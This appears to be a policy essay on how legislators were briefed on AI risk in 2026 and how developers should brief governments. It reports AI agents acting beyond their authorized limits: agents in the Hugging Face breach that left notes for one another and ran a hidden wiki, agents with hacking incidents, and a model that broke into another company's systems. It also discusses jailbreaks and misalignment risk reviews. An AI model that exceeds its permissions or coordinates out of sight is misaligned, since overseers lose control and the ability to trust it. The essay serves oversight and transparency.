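Neither a briefing nor a hearing uncovered any of this. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found the wiki by searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. A hearing might have helped, since a member could have asked "what activities?" as soon as Altman mentioned May and June. The exchange of letters took more than three weeks to get that far. But a hearing needs a committee chair who is willing to hold it. *Congress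 goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported on 4 September that requests for open hearings had failed and no committee seemed to be planning one.

European officials may have known about the incident sooner. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, according to Nolan. EU law requires developers of the riskiest general models to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, while no US law required OpenAI to disclose this one. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, which can't be determined without the date of the report.

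Legislators could still get the facts wrong after much had become public. Blumenthal wrote, citing The New York Times, that OpenAI had let the independent investigators see data from only one week of the operation. A week earlier, Casar had written that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Someone may have confused the length of the visit with the period the data covered. Both members' offices had staff working on the subject and a published report to consult, so members who had only heard about it in a meeting probably did no better.

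### Three experts in a private room

A few days after the Reuters report, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, quit Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

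Coxon's claim that AI developers hold this belief is much easier to check than the belief itself, and several colleagues confirmed the claim within days. But the top Democrat on a House committee told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. Although doubting such people is sensible for a legislator who hears many false alarms, it works badly on an estimate like Hubinger's, since someone who gives a 10 percent chance of disaster within the decade thinks it probably won't happen.

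Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed pausing AI development, invited colleagues from both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has become one of its best-known critics; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face breach (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*).

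The session was closed, like Schumer's first forum, but the guests were very different. The Next Web pointed out that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, and that the three experts had no direct stake in how Congress wrote the rules. They had no direct financial stake, but Tegmark leads a campaigning organization. He wants an "FDA for AI", modeled on the agency that approves American medicines, according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026). Hinton and Tegmark were both likely to argue for greater caution, so a well-informed skeptic would probably have added more than the second of them did.

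Cotra was the most useful guest for giving senators an accurate view, having seen evidence from inside OpenAI that none of them had. Cotra could tell senators what the investigators had examined and what the company had withheld from them. But Cotra had also written, in a line Irwin quoted, that the breach felt "more than 50% of the way" to AI taking over. That figure is not a probability, and no future event could show it to be right or wrong.

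Cirrone's account of the briefing, published three days later, describes it as bipartisan. There is no official record of who attended or what they asked. Tegmark, who had hoped to raise alarm about AI, said afterwards that concern was finally breaking through in Washington.

Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI on 23 September (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). They had announced the bill weeks before, so the briefing can't have been the reason for it. The following week, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations between Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill and no committee would act before the November election. We can't tell from the bills how much senators learned from the briefing, because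 they may have learned a great deal without changing what the Senate did.

### A forecast on the record

The open hearing that members had wanted in August took place on 30 September, though the chief executives did not have to testify about their companies under oath. Hawley, who had complained about monopolists in 2023, chaired a Senate subcommittee that heard Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI earlier that month and given the company until 1 October, the day after the hearing, to supply internal communications and technical records.

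Staff could immediately check some of the claims in Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). For example, he said that the nonprofit METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had spent only six days at OpenAI's offices, and Casar's letter gives the same number of days. Checking other claims, such as that OpenAI and Anthropic use around half their computing power for AI research and development, would require the companies' records.

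Kokotajlo also forecast about a 50 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, AI companies would succeed in training AI systems to do all of AI research, not only the coding. This is easy to misreport as a 50 percent chance of superintelligence or of a catastrophe. Kokotajlo called automating the research "a recipe for disaster" but gave no probability for the disaster.

A 50 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so this one isn't evidence of whether Kokotajlo is a good forecaster. Comparing it with listeners' own estimates can still help show who should have paid attention. A senator who thought the chance was 5 percent and ignored the testimony would score 0.90 if companies automate AI research by the deadline and 0.0025 if they don't, where lower is better. A senator who was already certain that it would happen should have become less worried after hearing Kokotajlo.

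The forecast still needs a threshold for counting as correct. If AI systems run every experiment by the end of 2028 but people still choose which questions to study, Kokotajlo and a skeptic could both claim to have been right. Committees often send witnesses written questions after a hearing, so Hawley's subcommittee could ask Kokotajlo what a company would have to show to meet the threshold, and how likely he thinks that is by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2030. It could ask OpenAI and Anthropic the same questions and publish the three sets of answers together.

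## How frontier AI developers should brief governments

Frontier AI developers decide what to write down, whom to send and what to leave out, though not whether a committee will hold a hearing. The practices recommended here would suit closed or open briefings. Nobody has tested them on legislators learning about AI, so the recommendations are based on the theory, experiments and episodes already described. Each practice would also have some downside for the companies.

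### An open statement and a closed annex

On 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators wrote to the Trump administration to ask how it decides when to restrict access to AI models. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Officials and the company then negotiated privately for 18 days. Later accounts described the concern as a narrow jailbreak. If the department had said so at the start, outside specialists could have judged whether the order was proportionate to the risk, without anyone learning how the jailbreak worked.

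Developers should likewise divide their own briefings into an open statement and a private annex. The open statement should give the main claims about risk, the company's confidence in each, the kind of evidence supporting it, and the incidents that have happened. The annex should hold only details that would help an attacker, such as the steps of a working jailbreak. Everything else should be public so that outsiders can correct it, and the encryption committee of the 1990s found that secret details mattered little to the broad policy argument.

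Sorting the material takes skilled people's time, and they will sometimes misjudge it. An attacker might also combine several harmless-looking facts, which is the best security argument for publishing less. Companies can reasonably put doubtful passages in the annex if an outsider reads both parts and reports whether the open one is a fair summary. The nonprofit evaluator METR did something similar in March 2026 for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), when its staff read the unredacted report and assessed the redactions in the public version. Sharing secrets with evaluators is also risky. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, apparently without reaching anything sensitive.

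Commercial secrets are harder to deal with. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. Withholding it protects Anthropic's lead and may also protect the public from a faster race, so a legislator cannot easily tell which motive mattered more.

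METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Every developer should attach a similar table to its public statement so that legislators know how much of the argument they must take on trust. Committee staff with security clearances could then read the withheld evidence at the company's office without taking copies. Staff might still leak it, and the company couldn't undo a leak to a rival.

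### Letting someone else present the findings

A company should ask an independent evaluator or the legislature's own technical staff to present the findings, and have its own experts there to answer questions. The field experiments gave tentative evidence that legislators give less weight to an advocate than to a neutral staffer who offers the same facts.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows what a second speaker can add. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".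 A senator who heard only Anthropic's rating might expect the risk to stay low while the safeguards remained in place, whereas a senator who also heard METR would expect it to rise as the models improved.

Several evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, though it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups. Two of them have described their terms, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's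 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Evaluator and company | Size or length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | No company veto; some redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
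| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, tests and internal use, within set limits | Public reports, including the limits on the work |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He pledged employee-like access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who helped find the German wiki, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Von Arx's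 group, Nightingale, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

Legislators need to hear the terms of access before the findings. The formal terms aren't enough, because they don't show how much a company actually withheld. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but removed nothing, and it later redacted most of the key evidence from the November assessment. The evaluator should say each time what the company refused to show and what it cut. Transluce has agreed to report which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and will give an unredacted copy of its findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A company could send the same copy to the cleared staff of one congressional committee.

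The main drawback for the company is losing control of its message. The best objection concerns the evaluator's independence. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it checks, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. An evaluator who fears losing access is in the same position as the experts in Prat's model, who say what protects their reputations. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence that the fear has not silenced it, but outsiders cannot see any criticisms it may have softened. It helps to hear from a second evaluator, to have legislative staff who owe the company nothing, and to use tests that another group can repeat, which Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said matters alongside access.

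### Numbers that someone can score

Developers should state their main risks as probabilities with a date and a threshold. Companies now rely heavily on words. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the claims that one severe kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. A legislator who hears only those phrases could take them to mean 2 percent and 70 percent, while another could take them to mean 10 percent and 55 percent.

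- First legislator: 0.02 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.006, or 0.6 percent
- Second legislator: 0.10 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.045, or 4.5 percent

Two legislators who hear a risk described only in words could leave the same briefing with estimates that differ by a factor of more than seven, without knowing it. Listeners also can't tell from words how much a risk has changed. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its February and August reports, but those labels don't show whether the estimate doubled or rose tenfold.

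A risk forecast that can be scored might give the probability that, by the end of 2027, one of the company's AI agents will cause more than $1 million of damage to an outside organization without anyone instructing it to. The company should also define what it is counting before anyone asks for a total. The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorized actions by two models in its tests, but said they came from a few connected behaviors. A company could truthfully describe such a record as "19 actions" or "a few behaviors".

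Thresholds need outside checking as well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated that threshold since its previous report. A legislator told that a model is "below the threshold" should ask who measured it and when the company last changed the threshold.

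A developer that gives legislators probabilities may turn out to be visibly wrong. Its experts may also object that nobody knows these probabilities and that a precise figure would mislead. But without any number, legislators have to make up their own, so the experts can give a range and say whether it is based on test data or judgment. An evaluator can present a competing estimate alongside it.

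Panic is a more serious worry, because a frightening figure may spread without its explanation. The public statement should therefore give the figure, the period it covers, the threshold it uses and the main reason to doubt it in a single sentence. Too much reassurance is no safer, as British officials found with BSE.

### Reviews under unpublished rules

Developers may be tempted to cite a government review instead of presenting their own evidence. In August 2026 the White House and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release, under which companies can hand over a model for up to 30 days. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, and a critic quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) called it "secret, voluntary rules". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook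 private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. A person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

Legislators learn very little from hearing that a model completed this review, because the standard it met is secret. Officials also asked for models as close to launch as possible, but Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

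A company can do better without waiting for the government by publishing, for every model it submits, the date and version, the dangers it tested for, the threshold it set for passing and the result. Classified tests would stay out of that record. The best objection is that developers could train a model until it scores just below a published danger threshold. Publishing the threshold but not the test questions, as school examiners do, reduces that problem.

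### Dissent and failed attempts

A briefing should include the strongest case that the company's own staff make against its conclusion, because a united front can hide early doubts, as the models of expert panels predict. Anthropic has published such a case before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible", and the company released it with an internal review and one by METR. Evan Hubinger, one of the two internal reviewers, gave the much gloomier ten-year extinction forecast eleven months later. Both judgments can be reasonable, because the report concerned existing models and the forecast covers a decade of new ones. A legislator who heard only one of them would have a poor idea of what people at Anthropic believe.

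Publishing dissent could make employees more guarded, and managers might choose a mild dissenter. Letting staff nominate the dissenter anonymously, or letting the outside evaluator choose, would partly address these problems. The company should also say how many colleagues share the dissenter's view, so that legislators don't mistake one person's opinion for a widely held one. Staff surveys can mislead too. METR (2026) found problems with the survey Anthropic used in its February risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

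Demonstrations need the same treatment. A company that shows a successful cyberattack should also say how many attempts it made, how many failed, and what a typical attempt looks like. When a company demonstrates a safeguard, the number of tests matters most. A safeguard that fails 1.5 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 200 tests in a row (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so such a record cannot rule out a failure rate of around 1 percent. At that rate, a million users' requests could produce thousands of failures.

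Showing failures makes a demonstration longer and duller. Typical results can also understate the danger when an attacker can easily make many attempts, because only one needs to succeed. If an attack works 5 percent of the time and the attacker can try it 50 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. Legislators need both the success rate of a single attempt and a realistic number of attempts to see why a 95 percent failure rate may still be alarming.

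### One account for every audience

Developers should give legislators, customers, investors and reporters the same account of a risk. In the theory of two audiences, a company that wants each audience to believe something different becomes honest only when both hear the same statement. Companies are tempted to vary their accounts. In early August, two OpenAI researchers told a security conference that agents involved in the Hugging Face breach had been leaving notes for one another since early May, but OpenAI's letter to House members at the end of August contained only the vague footnote about May and June. The footnote may have concerned other events, but the members could not tell.

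When a developer's account is wrong, the correction should go to everyone who received the original. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to Congress that its own agents' hacking incidents were best explained by a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then walked the letter back. A member who read the letter but missed the correction would still believe the original explanation. Publishing the account on a dated public page with a list of changes would prevent much of this.

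The company should also give the same few pages to members who attend, members who miss the meeting and all their staff. Several leading members missed Anthropic's Mythos demonstration in May, and in 2002 few members read past the summary of the Iraq estimate. The first page should therefore give the main numbers and the strongest dissent. A written text can leak, and lawyers will want to soften it. Members and the company can still talk candidly, and the company can send everyone a note of any new factual claim made in the meeting.

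Bad news about a model can move share prices, which complicates briefings. Anthropic had filed its papers for a public share sale by late October. A company might say that it can admit a problem only in private, but then a few people would hold information that US law forbids them to trade on. Publishing the statement at the same time as the briefing avoids this. The best objection to a company publishing alone is that it may hurt an honest company while a quieter rival escapes. Joint assessments reduce that risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so none of them had to release bad news alone. Secrecy doesn't keep markets calm either. The senators wrote that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the unexplained June order against Anthropic's models.

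A committee aide can also easily compare what a company told the committee about a danger with what it tells investors in share-sale documents. Investors can sue over misleading statements in those documents, which gives the company a reason to be accurate.

### Reporting incidents on a deadline

Companies should promise legislators a first report within 15 days of learning that an AI agent has acted outside its authorized limits. That is the usual period under the EU's rules. If OpenAI knew about the German wiki by the end of June, as the researchers who found it inferred, such a promise would have required the company to tell legislators by mid-July, two weeks before Altman met senators.

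An agent's actions should determine whether a company reports an incident, whatever the company calls it. By that standard, the label "misalignment" would not have excused silence about the wiki. When Meta's model broke into another company's systems, the contractor running the test stressed that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment. Such distinctions help engineers find the cause, but they are a poor reason to tell legislators nothing.

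Early reports will contain mistakes, and a low bar for reporting could overwhelm staff with minor incidents. Companies could limit both problems by sending a one-page notice that lists what they know, what they don't yet know and when the next update will come, and by reporting minor incidents as a monthly count. Companies will also argue that early disclosure helps other attackers before anyone has fixed the flaw. The notice can leave out the flaw, and the closed annex can describe it to the agencies that need to know.

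### Warnings that come with a draft law

PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts and former government evaluators who think Anthropic and OpenAI warn about AI to win public favor and a chance to set the terms of their own safety protocols. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in the fall gives this charge some support. Mowshowitz reports that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems, though it also had good provisions.

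Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. He also listed safety measures that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, including its support for SB 53, a California AI law, when regulation was unpopular. That is reasonable evidence of sincerity, but a sincere company can still prefer rules that suit it, and its commercial interest doesn't show that its warnings are false.

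Developers should present the evidence about risk in one session and their policy proposals in another, with a critic there to reply to the proposals. They should publish any bill text they give to legislators. Developers would lose the chance to propose a remedy while legislators are still worried, and busy legislators may resent a second meeting. Legislators may also reasonably want advice from the people who know the technology best, and they can still get it after they have had time to form their own estimate of the danger.

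### Scoring a single briefing

A committee can check whether a briefing made its members' beliefs more accurate at a cost of about 20 minutes.

1. Committee staff or an evaluator, but not the briefer, write about 20 statements about the subject. Some should have answers that are already known, and others should have a date by which the answer will be clear.
2. Staff word some statements so that the risky answer is "true" and others so that it is "false", because officials tend to lean toward yes.
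3. Before the briefing, each member privately gives the probability that each statement is true, using a code instead of a name.
4. Members answer again straight after the evidence, before anyone discusses policy.
5. Staff calculate Brier scores for the statements with known answers, and keep the other answers sealed until the dates arrive.

One member's results on four invented statements might look like this.

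| Statement | True? | Before | After | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's agents broke their limits more than five times last year | Yes | 40% | 70% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| An outsider has read the unredacted risk report | Yes | 50% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| The attack in the demonstration works on most attempts | No | 60% | 80% | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Federal law requires the company to report such incidents | No | 70% | 10% | 0.49 | 0.01 |
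| Average | | | | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The briefing roughly halved the member's average error but made the third answer worse. The demonstration probably led the member to overestimate the attack's reliability, and the company can correct that the next day.

Members gain nothing by shading their answers. If a member believes that a statement has probability q of being true but writes down p, the expected score is

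q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on what the member writes, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. A member who believes the probability is 30 percent but writes 60 percent to look concerned adds 0.09 to their expected score.

To separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of the week's news, the company can brief a random half of the committee on Tuesday, have both halves answer the questions on Wednesday, and brief the other half on Thursday. With only a dozen members in each half, one comparison will be noisy, so a committee would learn more by repeating it across several briefings.

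The committee won't know for years whether members' estimates of catastrophic risk were accurate, but it can already track how briefings change them. Suppose a well-informed member gives a danger a 20 percent chance, and expects that a briefing has a one in five chance of raising this estimate to 60 percent and a four in five chance of lowering it to 10 percent. The average of the possible new estimates is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 percent, the same as the original estimate. Honest evidence sometimes raises concern and sometimes lowers it, but someone with accurate beliefs shouldn't expect it to change their estimate on average. If ten briefings in a row by the same company leave members less worried, or ten by the same campaign group leave them more worried, either the members began with a consistent error or the briefer is selecting evidence that favors one side. Committee staff can find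 out which by asking an evaluator what the briefer left out.
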